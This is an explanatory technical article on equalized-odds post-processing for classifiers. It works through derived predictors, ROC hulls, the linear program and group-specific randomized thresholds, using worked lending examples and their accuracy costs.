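# Equalized-odds post-processing: how derived predictors work and what they cost

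## What the method does and the terms it needs

Equalized-odds post-processing is a machine-learning technique for correcting a classifier that has a higher error rate for one group of people than for another. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases with known outcomes and then sorts new cases into classes, usually yes and no. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to adjust the outputs of any trained classifier, group by group, so that its error rates match across groups.

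Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Among applicants who would have repaid, the model turns down a larger share in one group than in the other. This can happen when the lender has little data on a group that differs from the general population in ways that matter for the prediction, as Hardt (2016) explains in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a blog post that accompanied the paper. Similar problems occur in real credit markets. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson estimated that credit scores are substantially less precise for low-income and minority mortgage applicants. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform and found that a risk model built on the platform's own inputs overestimated the risk of lending to women, though their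 main finding concerns loan prices, not refusals.

The correction changes only the rule that turns the model's output into an approval or a refusal. The lender keeps the same training data, model and model outputs. The new rule, which Hardt and colleagues call a derived predictor, uses only the model's output and the applicant's group, and may include a random draw. Income, job history and the rest of the application affect the decision only through the model's output, so two applicants from the same group with the same output have the same chance of a loan. The lender needs past cases with known outputs, groups and true outcomes to build the rule, but only the output and the group to apply it to a new applicant.

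### Error rates from a table of counts

The protected attribute (A) is the group membership, such as race or sex, across which the lender compares error rates. Take two groups, blue and orange, the colours that Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt use in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the 2016 paper. For each applicant the model computes a score (R), a number that is higher when the model judges repayment more likely. The lender picks a threshold and approves everyone whose score lies above it. Suppose that it does so for 100 applicants from each group, and that it somehow knows how all 200 would have behaved, including the ones it refused. (Real lenders do not know this.)

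| | Blue | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 16 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 18 |
| Would default, refused | 32 | 42 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of truly positive cases, which here means people who would repay. It is 60 in 100 for blue and 40 in 100 for orange.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive. Of the 60 blue applicants who would repay, the lender approves 48, a TPR of 0.8. Of the 40 orange applicants who would repay, it approves 24, a TPR of 0.6. The lender therefore refuses 40% of creditworthy orange applicants, compared with 20% of creditworthy blue applicants.

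The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier marks positive. It is 8 of 40, or 0.2, for blue applicants and 18 of 60, or 0.3, for orange applicants. So the model misses a larger share of the orange applicants who would repay and also approves a larger share of those who would not.

A group's operating point is the pair of its two rates, (FPR, TPR). Blue operates at (0.2, 0.8) and orange at (0.3, 0.6). A perfect classifier would operate at (0, 1).

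The "positive" class can be a bad outcome for the person concerned. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that models for predicting default commonly treat default as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. In such a model, a creditworthy applicant whom the lender refuses is a false positive. Readers have to check which outcome each paper treats as positive before they can tell whether two papers equalize the same thing.

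Changing the threshold moves the operating point. Suppose a stricter threshold approves 14 of the 40 orange repayers and 6 of the 60 orange defaulters, which gives (0.1, 0.35), and a looser one approves 30 of each, which gives (0.5, 0.75). Refusing everyone gives (0, 0), and approving everyone gives (1, 1). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the set of operating points that a score can reach as the threshold varies, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. Each group has its own curve, which lies higher where the score better separates repayers from defaulters.

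A lender can also reach points off the curve by choosing between thresholds at random. If it tosses a fair coin for each orange applicant to decide between the present threshold and the looser one, its expected operating point is halfway between the two, at (0.4, 0.675). Such mixtures fill out the ROC hull, the region between the curve and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On the diagonal, the classifier approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as it would if it approved applicants at random.

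The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the TPR difference and the FPR difference between groups. In the table the differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.2. With three or more groups, each difference is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's rate, which is how Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, computes it. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021), a study of classifiers that detect toxic comments, uses the same maximum but notes that other studies average the two differences. The average here would be 0.15, so the same classifier can look fairer in one paper than in another only because the formulas differ.

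### Equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity

Write Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the classifier's decision, each equal to 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as independence of Ŷ and A given Y. Put less formally, once someone knows whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group tells them nothing more about how likely the lender was to approve. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups this comes to two equations:

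P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = orange, Y = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = orange, Y = 0)

The top line equates the true positive rates and the bottom line the false positive rates. A classifier satisfies both exactly when its equalized-odds gap is zero. The definition extends to scores. If a score R is independent of A given Y, the groups' ROC curves coincide, and any single threshold gives both groups the same rates.

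This criterion uses only the eight counts in the body of the table. An outsider can therefore check it easily, even when the lender keeps its model secret, but the check doesn't show how the model reached its decisions. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this limit with two invented cases. In one, the best available score uses a trait such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps predict repayment only because it indicates the applicant's group. In the other, the best score is the applicant's wealth or income, which predicts repayment directly and differs between groups. Most people would judge the two models differently, but group, outcome and score have identical statistics in both cases, so no test based on those statistics can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of unfairness, and they don't treat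 a pass as proof of fairness either.

Equal opportunity keeps only the top equation, so it requires equal true positive rates but not equal false positive rates. Applicants who would repay then have the same chance of a loan in every group, while the chance for those who would default may differ by group. Equal opportunity suits settings where the positive outcome is a benefit and the main worry is that deserving people miss out. In the table, the lender would have to equalize the true positive rates of 0.8 and 0.6 but could leave the false positive rates at 0.2 and 0.3. If the model treats default as the positive class, protecting creditworthy applicants in the same way requires equal false positive rates.

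Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, regardless of who would repay. In the table, the lender approves 56% of blue applicants and 42% of orange ones, so it fails this test too.

Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity for two reasons, crediting earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a lender can satisfy it by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, it rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 60% of blue applicants and 40% of orange ones, which violates demographic parity. Equalized odds always allows the perfect predictor, whose operating point is (0, 1) in every group.

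The two criteria also conflict when base rates differ between groups. A group's approval share equals TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate). If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval shares differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. With unequal base rates, this is zero only when TPR equals FPR, which means approval is unrelated to whether an applicant would repay. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a made-up mortgage example. The bank preselects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups, and so meets both criteria with a classifier that carries no information. They also explain that demographic parity remains popular in legal and professional frameworks despite such problems because an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's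 true outcome, whereas checking equalized odds requires those outcomes.

### Three places to intervene

A lender can try to narrow the gap at three stages. Pre-processing transforms the data before training so that the features no longer carry information about the group. In-processing builds the fairness requirement into the objective that the learning algorithm optimizes during training. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs. The 2016 method is a form of post-processing.

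Barocas and colleagues compare the three approaches mainly by what each requires of the person applying it. Pre-processing produces a cleaned dataset that can be used to train any later model. Intervening during training can give the most useful classifier, because the algorithm optimizes accuracy and fairness together, but it requires access to the raw data and the training code, and a technique written for one class of models often doesn't work for another. Post-processing works on any model whose outputs are visible, so a bank can use it on credit scores bought from an outside company, whose model the bank can't retrain. Baldini and colleagues chose post-processing for language models partly because fine-tuning a model again costs much more than adjusting its answers. However, post-processing requires the lender to use group membership openly when making a decision, often by setting different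 thresholds for different groups, and many people object to this.

### Two meanings of "single point"

Descriptions of the 2016 method often mention a single point, and the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Equalized odds requires every group to have the same operating point, meaning the same false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR), so blue at (0.2, 0.8) and orange at (0.3, 0.6) must move to a shared point. If that point is (0.3, 0.6), nothing changes for orange applicants, but the lender now approves 36 of the 60 blue repayers instead of 48, and 12 of the 40 blue defaulters instead of 8. Other shared points also satisfy the definition, including (0, 0), where the lender refuses everybody. The method therefore also needs a cost for each kind of mistake, and it selects the shared point with the lowest expected cost. When the model's outputs are plain yes or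 no, it does this by solving a small linear program. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) explains that the search involves only two numbers, one FPR and one TPR, however many groups there are, and that the point must lie in the region shared by all the groups' ROC hulls.

The other meaning concerns the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Researchers compare methods on a chart with accuracy on one axis and the equalized-odds gap on the other, and each (accuracy, gap) pair is a trade-off point. A method with an adjustable setting produces a curve of these points, so a user can choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Baldini and colleagues tested one such method, the Fair Score Transformer, alongside the 2016 method, which produced a single point on their chart. They list the 2016 method's lack of this choice as a limitation. They also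 call the (accuracy, gap) pair an "operating point", a term that elsewhere means (FPR, TPR), which is where much of the confusion starts.

Changing the weights on the two kinds of mistake changes the operating point the groups share, but it does not let the user choose the size of the gap between their error rates. A lender that fears defaults more than lost customers will get a different shared point from one that weighs them equally, but in both cases the gap is zero on the data used to fit the correction.

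In a relaxed version of the correction, the user sets a slack r, the largest gap allowed between the groups' rates. With r = 0.05, the blue and orange TPRs may differ by up to 0.05, and so may the FPRs. The groups no longer have to share an operating point, although each value of r still gives a single trade-off point. Varying r traces a curve of these trade-off points. Cruz and Hardt think people have usually applied post-processing in its strict form mainly because a simple, fast procedure for exact equality already existed, while popular software packages offered no efficient way to relax it.

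## Building the corrected predictor from yes/no outputs

The correction is easiest to work out when the original model outputs only yes or no. Hardt and colleagues define a derived predictor Ỹ as a possibly random function of the output R and the protected attribute A alone. Here R is the yes/no decision Ŷ, so Ỹ = g(Ŷ, A, U), where U is a random draw unrelated to the applicant.

Given Ŷ and A, Ỹ is independent of the true outcome Y and of the other features. Chen (2021) explains in the lecture notes *Algorithmic fairness* that the independence from Y is needed because the rule has to work for a new applicant, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

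### Four probabilities

With two groups and a yes/no output, an applicant is in one of four situations: blue or orange, approved or refused by the original model. The rule needs only one number for each situation, the chance of a final yes. For a group a, write

k = P(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), the chance of keeping a yes

u = P(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = a), the chance of upgrading a no to a yes

Each group has its own k and u, making four probabilities in all. Setting k = 1 and u = 0 leaves the model's decisions unchanged. Some papers, including *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017), instead use the probability of reversing each decision, which is 1 − k for a positive.

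Let (f, t) be a group's original operating point, its FPR and TPR, and let (F, T) be the new one. Among the group's truly negative members, a share f had a yes and a share 1 − f had a no. Among its truly positive members the shares are t and 1 − t. So

F = k·f + u·(1 − f)

T = k·t + u·(1 − t)

The same k and u appear in both lines because the rule cannot tell a repayer from a defaulter with the same output.

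For example, moving the blue applicants to orange's operating point of (0.3, 0.6) requires k = 0.7 and u = 0.2. On average, the rule then approves 0.7 × 48 + 0.2 × 12 = 36 of the 60 blue repayers and 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 32 = 12 of the 40 blue defaulters.

### The points a group can reach

Setting k and u to 0 or 1 gives four rules without any randomness.

| Rule for the group | k | u | Operating point | Blue |
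|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Keep the model's decision | 1 | 0 | (f, t) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Reverse the model's decision | 0 | 1 | (1 − f, 1 − t) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

These four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and Hardt and colleagues prove that a derived predictor can reach every point in it and none outside it. This is because the possible pairs (k, u) fill a square, and F and T are linear in k and u, so they map the square to the quadrilateral, corner to corner. The half above the diagonal is the ROC hull of a yes/no output. The half below it matters only if the model does worse than chance for some group, in which case reversing its decisions helps.

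To find the k and u that reach a chosen point, subtract the equation for F from the equation for T:

T − F = (k − u)·(t − f)

This gives k − u, and then u = F − (k − u)·f. Moving blue from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.6) requires k − u = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so u = 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 and k = 0.7. Chen shows that the answer is unique unless f = t, in which case the quadrilateral shrinks to the diagonal because the model's output doesn't help predict who in the group will repay.

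The subtraction also shows that the correction cannot increase the size of the difference between TPR and FPR, since k − u lies between −1 and 1. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, equals (1 + T − F)/2. So if the model does better than chance in every group, balanced accuracy at the shared operating point cannot exceed the lowest balanced accuracy any group had before the correction.

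### The linear program

The shared operating point (F, T) must lie where the two groups' quadrilaterals overlap. They always overlap because each contains the whole diagonal, but a predictor on the diagonal is no better than random guessing. The lender looks for the point in the overlap with the lowest expected cost.

Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, c_FN the cost of a false negative, and π the base rate in the whole population. Only truly negative people can become false positives, and only truly positive people can become false negatives, so the expected cost per person is

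c_FP·(1 − π)·F + c_FN·π·(1 − T)

Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, prove that minimizing the expected loss is the same as minimizing this base-rate-weighted sum. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the two groups, the full problem is:

minimize c_FP·(1 − π)·F + c_FN·π·(1 − T)

over k₀, u₀, k₁ and u₁, each between 0 and 1,

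subject to

F = k₀·f₀ + u₀·(1 − f₀) = k₁·f₁ + u₁·(1 − f₁)

T = k₀·t₀ + u₀·(1 − t₀) = k₁·t₁ + u₁·(1 − t₁)

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly and exactly. Hardt and colleagues prove that its solution has the lowest expected loss of any equalized-odds predictor derived from Ŷ and A.

When both mistakes cost the same, the objective can also be written directly from the table of counts. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, give each of the four probabilities a coefficient: the share of people in that situation who are truly negative minus the share who are truly positive. For the lender, using counts instead of shares, the quantity to minimize is

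−40·k_blue + 20·u_blue − 6·k_orange + 26·u_orange

The −40, for example, is the 8 defaulters minus the 48 repayers among the approved blue applicants. Refusing everyone would produce 100 mistakes, one for each repayer, and the expression gives the change from that number. The original decisions (both k at 1, both u at 0) give −46, or 54 mistakes among 200 applicants. The corrected rule with k_blue = 0.7, u_blue = 0.2 and orange unchanged gives −28 + 4 − 6 = −30, or 70 mistakes. This is the fewest the lender can make under equalized odds, so the requirement adds 16 mistakes and lowers accuracy from 0.73 to 0.65.

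Small cases can be solved by hand. Points with equal expected loss lie on parallel lines, so some corner of the overlap is always optimal. The only corners worth checking are (0, 0), (1, 1), either group's operating point if it lies inside the other group's quadrilateral, and any point where the upper edges of the two quadrilaterals cross.

The calculation changes little with more groups, because m groups have 2m probabilities and 2(m − 1) equations, which always leaves two free numbers. Morina and colleagues treat every combination of two genders, two age bands and five racial categories as a separate group, giving 20 groups. Exact equality across them would take 40 probabilities and 38 equations, which a computer can still solve easily. The difficulty is that the shared point must lie in all 20 quadrilaterals, and adding a group can only shrink their overlap or leave it unchanged.

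### Case A: one group has the better model

Suppose the model operates at (0.1, 0.9) for group 0 and at (0.3, 0.7) for group 1. Both groups have a base rate of 0.5, and both kinds of mistake count equally. Group 1's quadrilateral lies entirely inside group 0's, so the overlap is group 1's quadrilateral. Its corner at (0.3, 0.7) is the optimum, with an accuracy of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for refusing or approving everyone.

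Group 1 keeps its original decisions. For group 0, k − u = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so u = 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 and k = 0.75. The corrected predictor therefore keeps each of group 0's positive predictions with probability 0.75 and changes each negative prediction to positive with probability 0.25.

In effect, the corrected predictor reverses a random quarter of group 0's decisions. Out of every 100 decisions in that group, 90 were right and 10 were wrong. On average, the reversals make 22.5 of the right decisions wrong and 2.5 of the wrong ones right, so accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7. This is called levelling down, because it reaches equality by making group 0, the better-served group, worse off without helping group 1.

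This solution doesn't depend on the groups' relative sizes, because they enter the program only through the overall base rate π, which is 0.5 here whatever the mix. Both groups therefore get the error rates of group 1's weaker model, even when group 1 is small. If group 0 is 80% of the population, overall accuracy falls from 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 to 0.70. If it is 99%, accuracy falls from 0.898 to 0.70.

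Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a decision maker who wants better results has to build a better predictor for the group with the worst one. That works if the decision maker can improve the predictor, for instance by collecting more data on group 1, but a bank that buys its scores from another company may have no way to do so.

Equal opportunity, which drops the equation for false positives, loses less accuracy in this case. With groups of equal size, group 1's predictions again stay unchanged, while group 0 keeps 7/9 of its positive predictions and all of its negative ones. Group 0 then has an FPR of roughly 0.08 and a TPR of 0.7, with an accuracy of 0.81 instead of 0.70. Under equal opportunity, the optimal solution does depend on group sizes. If group 0 is 80% of the population, the optimal solution leaves its predictions unchanged and switches two thirds of group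 1's negative predictions to positive. This raises group 1's TPR to 0.9, but its FPR rises to 0.77 and its accuracy drops to 0.57.

### Case B: both groups lose accuracy

Now suppose group 0 operates at (0.1, 0.55) and group 1 at (0.3, 0.9), with the same base rate and costs as before. The model predicts yes less readily for group 0 than for group 1. Neither point lies inside the other group's quadrilateral, so neither group can move to the other's rates.

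The best shared point is where the upper edges cross. Group 0's edge from (0.1, 0.55) to (1, 1) has slope 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so its equation is T = 0.5 + 0.5F. Group 1's edge from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.9) has equation T = 3F. The edges cross where 3F = 0.5 + 0.5F, which gives F = 0.2 and T = 0.6.

A point on an edge is a mixture of the two rules at its ends, so only one of a group's two probabilities has to change:

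- Group 0 mixes its own decisions with approving everyone. It keeps every positive (k = 1), and 0.1 + 0.9u = 0.2 gives u = 1/9, so one in nine of its negatives becomes a positive.
- Group 1 mixes its own decisions with refusing everyone. It upgrades no negatives (u = 0), and 0.3k = 0.2 gives k = 2/3, so two thirds of its positives survive.

With 100 truly positive and 100 truly negative people in each group, the numbers come out whole.

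| | Group 0 before | Group 0 after | Group 1 before | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 55 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| False positives | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 145 | 140 | 160 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 0.725 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Decisions become less accurate for both groups. Group 0 gains 5 true positives but also 10 false positives, while group 1 avoids 10 false positives but loses 30 true positives. In case A, the shared accuracy at least matched that of the worse-served group. Here it is lower than either group's original accuracy, because the two original operating points trade off false positives and false negatives differently, and only random mixing can make them equal.

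### When the best solution is a constant

The linear program sometimes returns a constant predictor, which gives everyone the same answer, because that predictor has the lowest expected loss of those that satisfy equalized odds.

In case A with equal costs, the optimal predictor depends on the common base rate π. The predictor at (0.3, 0.7) misclassifies 30% of positives and 30% of negatives, so its accuracy is 0.7 at any base rate. Refusing everyone has an accuracy of 1 − π, and approving everyone has an accuracy of π. Refusing everyone is therefore optimal when the base rate is below 0.3, and approving everyone is optimal when it is above 0.7. At exactly 0.3, refusing everyone ties with (0.3, 0.7) and with every point on the edge between them. Awasthi and colleagues note that the program may have more than one solution, and by convention they choose the constant predictor whenever it is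 optimal.

With a base rate of 0.2 and 100 people in each group, the original model gets 90 decisions right in group 0 and 70 in group 1, for an overall accuracy of 0.80. The corrected predictor predicts "no" for everyone and gets 80 right in each group, so overall accuracy stays at 0.80 while the equalized-odds gap falls from 0.2 to zero. But it misses all 40 of the truly positive people, 32 of whom the original model identified. A report that listed only accuracy and the gap would omit this and show an improvement with no loss of accuracy.

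The trouble comes from group 1, where only 14 of the 38 people the model marks positive really are. The lender would be more accurate in that group if it ignored the model and refused everyone. The model is useful in group 0, where 18 of the 26 people marked positive really are, but equalized odds requires both groups to have the same error rates, and here those are the rates that suit group 1.

A lender can test for this before solving anything. Let K = c_FP·(1 − π)/(c_FN·π). Provided that TPR exceeds FPR in every group, the optimum is not a constant exactly when

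largest (1 − t)/(1 − f) of any group < K < smallest t/f of any group

The ratio t/f measures how strongly a yes from the model indicates a truly positive case. Refusing everyone is optimal if K is at or above the smallest t/f, and approving everyone is optimal if K is at or below the largest (1 − t)/(1 − f). In case A, the two limits are 3/7 and 7/3, which correspond to base rates of 0.7 and 0.3. In case B, they are 0.5 and 3, so the predictor gives everyone the same decision at base rates below 0.25 or above 2/3. For the case with no fairness constraint, Morina and colleagues prove inequalities of the same form, using each group's own base rate, for when randomly changing a model's decisions cannot reduce its expected loss.

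The objective causes the collapse in case A. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that under mild assumptions post-processing can always produce a nontrivial equalized-odds predictor. At a base rate of 0.2, the point (0.3, 0.7) is still available, and the program returns the constant predictor only because its accuracy is 0.80, compared with 0.70 at that point.

Sometimes, though, no useful point exists. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which group membership predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature. Suppose the group matches the outcome 95% of the time and the feature matches it 90% of the time. A model trained only for accuracy uses the group and ignores the feature, so it predicts yes for everyone in one group and no for everyone in the other. The operating points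 are (1, 1) and (0, 0), both quadrilaterals shrink to the diagonal, and the corrected predictor is no better than a coin toss. A predictor that used only the feature would have satisfied equalized odds with 90% accuracy, but post-processing cannot recover it because the model's output doesn't depend on the feature.

Sometimes the fairness constraint, rather than post-processing, is the reason a predictor is constant. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove that for some data, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity can beat the accuracy of the best constant predictor, which they call the trivial accuracy. This holds even for classifiers with access to every feature, but it can happen only when the features leave the outcome partly uncertain. In one of their examples, the base rate and the trivial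 accuracy are both 0.65. The best unconstrained classifier reaches about 0.69, but no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity exceeds 0.65. Since equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity, the same limit applies to it.

The signs of collapse are easy to see for anyone who looks at the rates themselves:

- TPR and FPR are both 0 or both 1 in every group.
- All the fitted probabilities are 0, or all are 1.
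- Accuracy equals the larger of π and 1 − π.
- Balanced accuracy is 0.5. In case A with groups of equal size, it falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while plain accuracy stays at 0.80.

Looking at the rates also reveals less extreme problems. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a demographic-parity constraint to a model that predicts default on loans from the online platform Lending Club. Before the correction, the model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction brought this ratio close to 1 by raising the share flagged in every quarter from under 4% to about 40%, twice the actual default rate. Part of that rise may be due to the correction also switching the objective to balanced accuracy, rather than to the fairness constraint. Narla did not measure the two effects separately.

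If the optimum is a constant, the lender should first check whether the costs are right. Plain accuracy treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad, which is seldom true when positives are rare and worth finding. In case A with a base rate of 0.2, the program returns to (0.3, 0.7) once a missed positive costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a false alarm. Above a ratio of about 9.3, approving everyone becomes cheapest. Some software makes this choice for the user. IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), in the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, leaves base rates out of its objective and in effect maximizes balanced accuracy, so in case A it would select (0.3, 0.7) at any base rate.

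## Building it from scores with group-specific thresholds

Most classifiers compute a score before making a yes-or-no decision. A lender that has the score can often build a better correction from it than from the final decisions because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, a continuous score can carry more information than a binary answer. A lender that sees only a yes knows that the applicant scored above the threshold, but not by how much.

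### Why one threshold per group is rarely enough

Using a separate threshold for each group sometimes equalizes both TPR and FPR. Suppose orange applicants' credit scores have the same distribution as blue applicants' but shifted 20 points lower, both among repayers and among defaulters. The two ROC curves then contain the same points, reached at different thresholds, so setting the orange threshold 20 points lower gives both groups the same TPR and FPR. Hardt and colleagues call these matching ROC curves. In both of their invented cases, one about home language and one about income, the best score differs between groups by such a shift.

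Separate thresholds can't make up for a score that distinguishes repayers from defaulters less well in one group. Changing a group's threshold moves it along its own ROC curve, and equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point, so the curves have to meet. They always meet at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where everyone gets the same decision. If one group's curve lies above the other's everywhere in between, they share no other point. Curves that do cross may cross at a point that isn't useful, such as one where the lender approves only a tenth of the repayers. With three or more groups, all the curves have to pass through a single point. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) also concludes that single thresholds often cannot satisfy a criterion that constrains two rates at once.

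### Drawing lots between two thresholds

Randomness fills the gap, as it did for yes/no outputs. For each group, the lender picks a low threshold, a high threshold and a probability p, and then:

- refuses everyone who scores below the low threshold
- approves everyone who scores above the high threshold
- approves each applicant in between with probability p.

This is the same as choosing a threshold at random for each applicant, the low one with probability p and the high one otherwise. The group's expected operating point is therefore a weighted average of the two thresholds' operating points:

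F = p·F_low + (1 − p)·F_high

T = p·T_low + (1 − p)·T_high

As p goes from 0 to 1, the operating point moves in a straight line from the high threshold's point to the low threshold's. If the ROC curve is continuous, such lines reach every point in the group's ROC hull, so two thresholds are always enough. Real data contain a limited number of distinct scores, so the curve is a set of separate points, and some points inside the hull require mixing three rules.

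Mixing also helps where an ROC curve falls below the straight line between two of its points. Choosing randomly between the thresholds at those two points gives a higher TPR than a single threshold with the same FPR.

The probability p is the same for everyone between the thresholds, whether they just missed the high one or barely cleared the low one. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* calls this fixed randomisation and grants that it is effective, but criticizes it on several grounds.

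### Finding the best shared point

The candidates are the points in the intersection of the groups' ROC hulls. For any sensible loss function, the best one lies on the intersection's upper edge, because any point below that edge has a lower TPR at the same FPR.

The upper edge is the pointwise minimum of the groups' curves, meaning the lowest TPR that any group's curve reaches at each FPR. Where a curve has a dent, the straight top of its hull replaces it. Hardt and colleagues describe this edge as effectively the ROC curve of the equalized-odds predictors. The group with the weakest curve at a given FPR limits the TPR for every group, and when the curves cross, the limiting group changes with the FPR.

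The lender then looks for the point on the edge with the lowest expected cost, using the same cost formula as in the yes/no case. The minimum of several concave curves is concave, so the cost along the edge has no second dip, and ternary search can find the minimum. It compares the cost at two FPRs, one third and two thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the higher-cost point, and repeats. Seventeen rounds narrow the FPR to within about 0.001. With a limited number of distinct scores, the edge consists of straight segments, and the lender only needs to check its corners.

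### A worked example

Suppose a model gives each applicant a high, middle or low score, and that each group has 100 truly positive and 100 truly negative members.

| Score | Group 0 positives | Group 0 negatives | Group 1 positives | Group 1 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Low | 10 | 70 | 15 | 60 |

A strict threshold approves only high scores, and a loose one approves high and middle scores. Group 0's ROC corners are (0.1, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9), and group 1's are (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.85). Without a fairness constraint, the loose threshold is the most accurate for both groups. Its decisions are correct for 160 of 200 people in group 0 and 145 of 200 in group 1, for an overall accuracy of 0.7625.

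No choice of thresholds gives the two groups the same TPR and FPR, except approving everyone or refusing everyone. The strict threshold comes closest, with a TPR of 0.6 in both groups but FPRs of 0.1 and 0.2.

Group 1's curve lies below group 0's throughout, so the intersection is group 1's hull. Accuracy at the hull's corners is 0.5 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), 0.70 at (0.2, 0.6) and 0.725 at (0.4, 0.85), so the shared optimum is (0.4, 0.85). Group 1 keeps its loose threshold, and overall accuracy falls from 0.7625 to 0.725.

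Group 0 has to give up accuracy to get there, in two steps:

1. It moves along its own upper edge to an FPR of 0.4 by mixing the loose threshold with approving everyone. If w is the chance of approving everyone, 0.3 + 0.7w = 0.4, so w = 1/7. The TPR at this point is about 0.914, which is too high.
2. It brings the TPR down without changing the FPR. With probability q, the rule ignores the score and approves the applicant with probability 0.4, which on its own would give the operating point (0.4, 0.4). Solving 0.4q + 0.914(1 − q) = 0.85 gives q = 0.125.

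The rule ignores the score one time in eight. A group 0 applicant with a high or middle score has a 92.5% chance of approval, and one with a low score has a 17.5% chance. On average, this approves 85 of the 100 positives and 40 of the 100 negatives, the same as in group 1. The combination has three parts because the target lies strictly inside group 0's hull and no line between two of the group's threshold points passes through the target. *Core concepts*, the guide to Cruz and Hardt's open-source package error_parity, describes the same construction, with at most two thresholds and, if needed, a purely random classifier.

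Other lotteries reach the same point. In group 0, the lender could approve every applicant with a high score, 29 in 38 of those with a middle score (about 76%) and 8 in 38 of those with a low score (about 21%). This also approves 85 positives and 40 negatives on average, so the two rules have the same accuracy and the same equalized-odds gap. But the earlier rule refuses 7.5% of the applicants with high scores by lot, while this one refuses none of them. A lender that cares about this difference has to specify which lottery to use.

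### Why equal opportunity can do without the lottery

Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs. A continuous ROC curve passes through every TPR between 0 and 1, so for any target TPR, each group has a single threshold that reaches it. Hardt and colleagues find the best target TPR with another ternary search.

In the worked example the curves have gaps, so a little randomness remains. The best shared TPR is 0.85. Group 1 keeps its loose threshold, and group 0 approves all its high scorers, a random five sixths of its middle scorers and none of its low scorers. Group 0's FPR is then about 0.27. Overall accuracy is about 0.758, compared with 0.7625 originally and 0.725 under equalized odds. With a finer score, group 0 could use a threshold inside the middle band instead of random selection.

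An example in the Fairlearn user guide shows how small the random part can be on real data. The model predicts hospital readmission, and the correction equalizes the TPR between women and men. Women with scores between 0.096 and 0.110 have about a 37% chance of a positive prediction. For men, the randomized band runs from 0.099 to 0.104, but the chance within it is about 0.2%, so almost all of them get a negative prediction.

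### What the lender loses by using only labels

A lender can turn scores into yes/no decisions and run the linear program on those. This keeps only one point from each group's ROC curve, so the result depends on the thresholds used to make the decisions. The table shows the results of the yes/no method on the worked example, with equal costs.

| Thresholds behind the labels | Accuracy before | Shared operating point | Accuracy after |
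|---|---|---|---|
| Loose for both groups | 0.7625 | (0.4, 0.85) | 0.725 |
| Strict for both groups | 0.725 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.70 |
| Loose for group 0, strict for group 1 | 0.75 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.70 |
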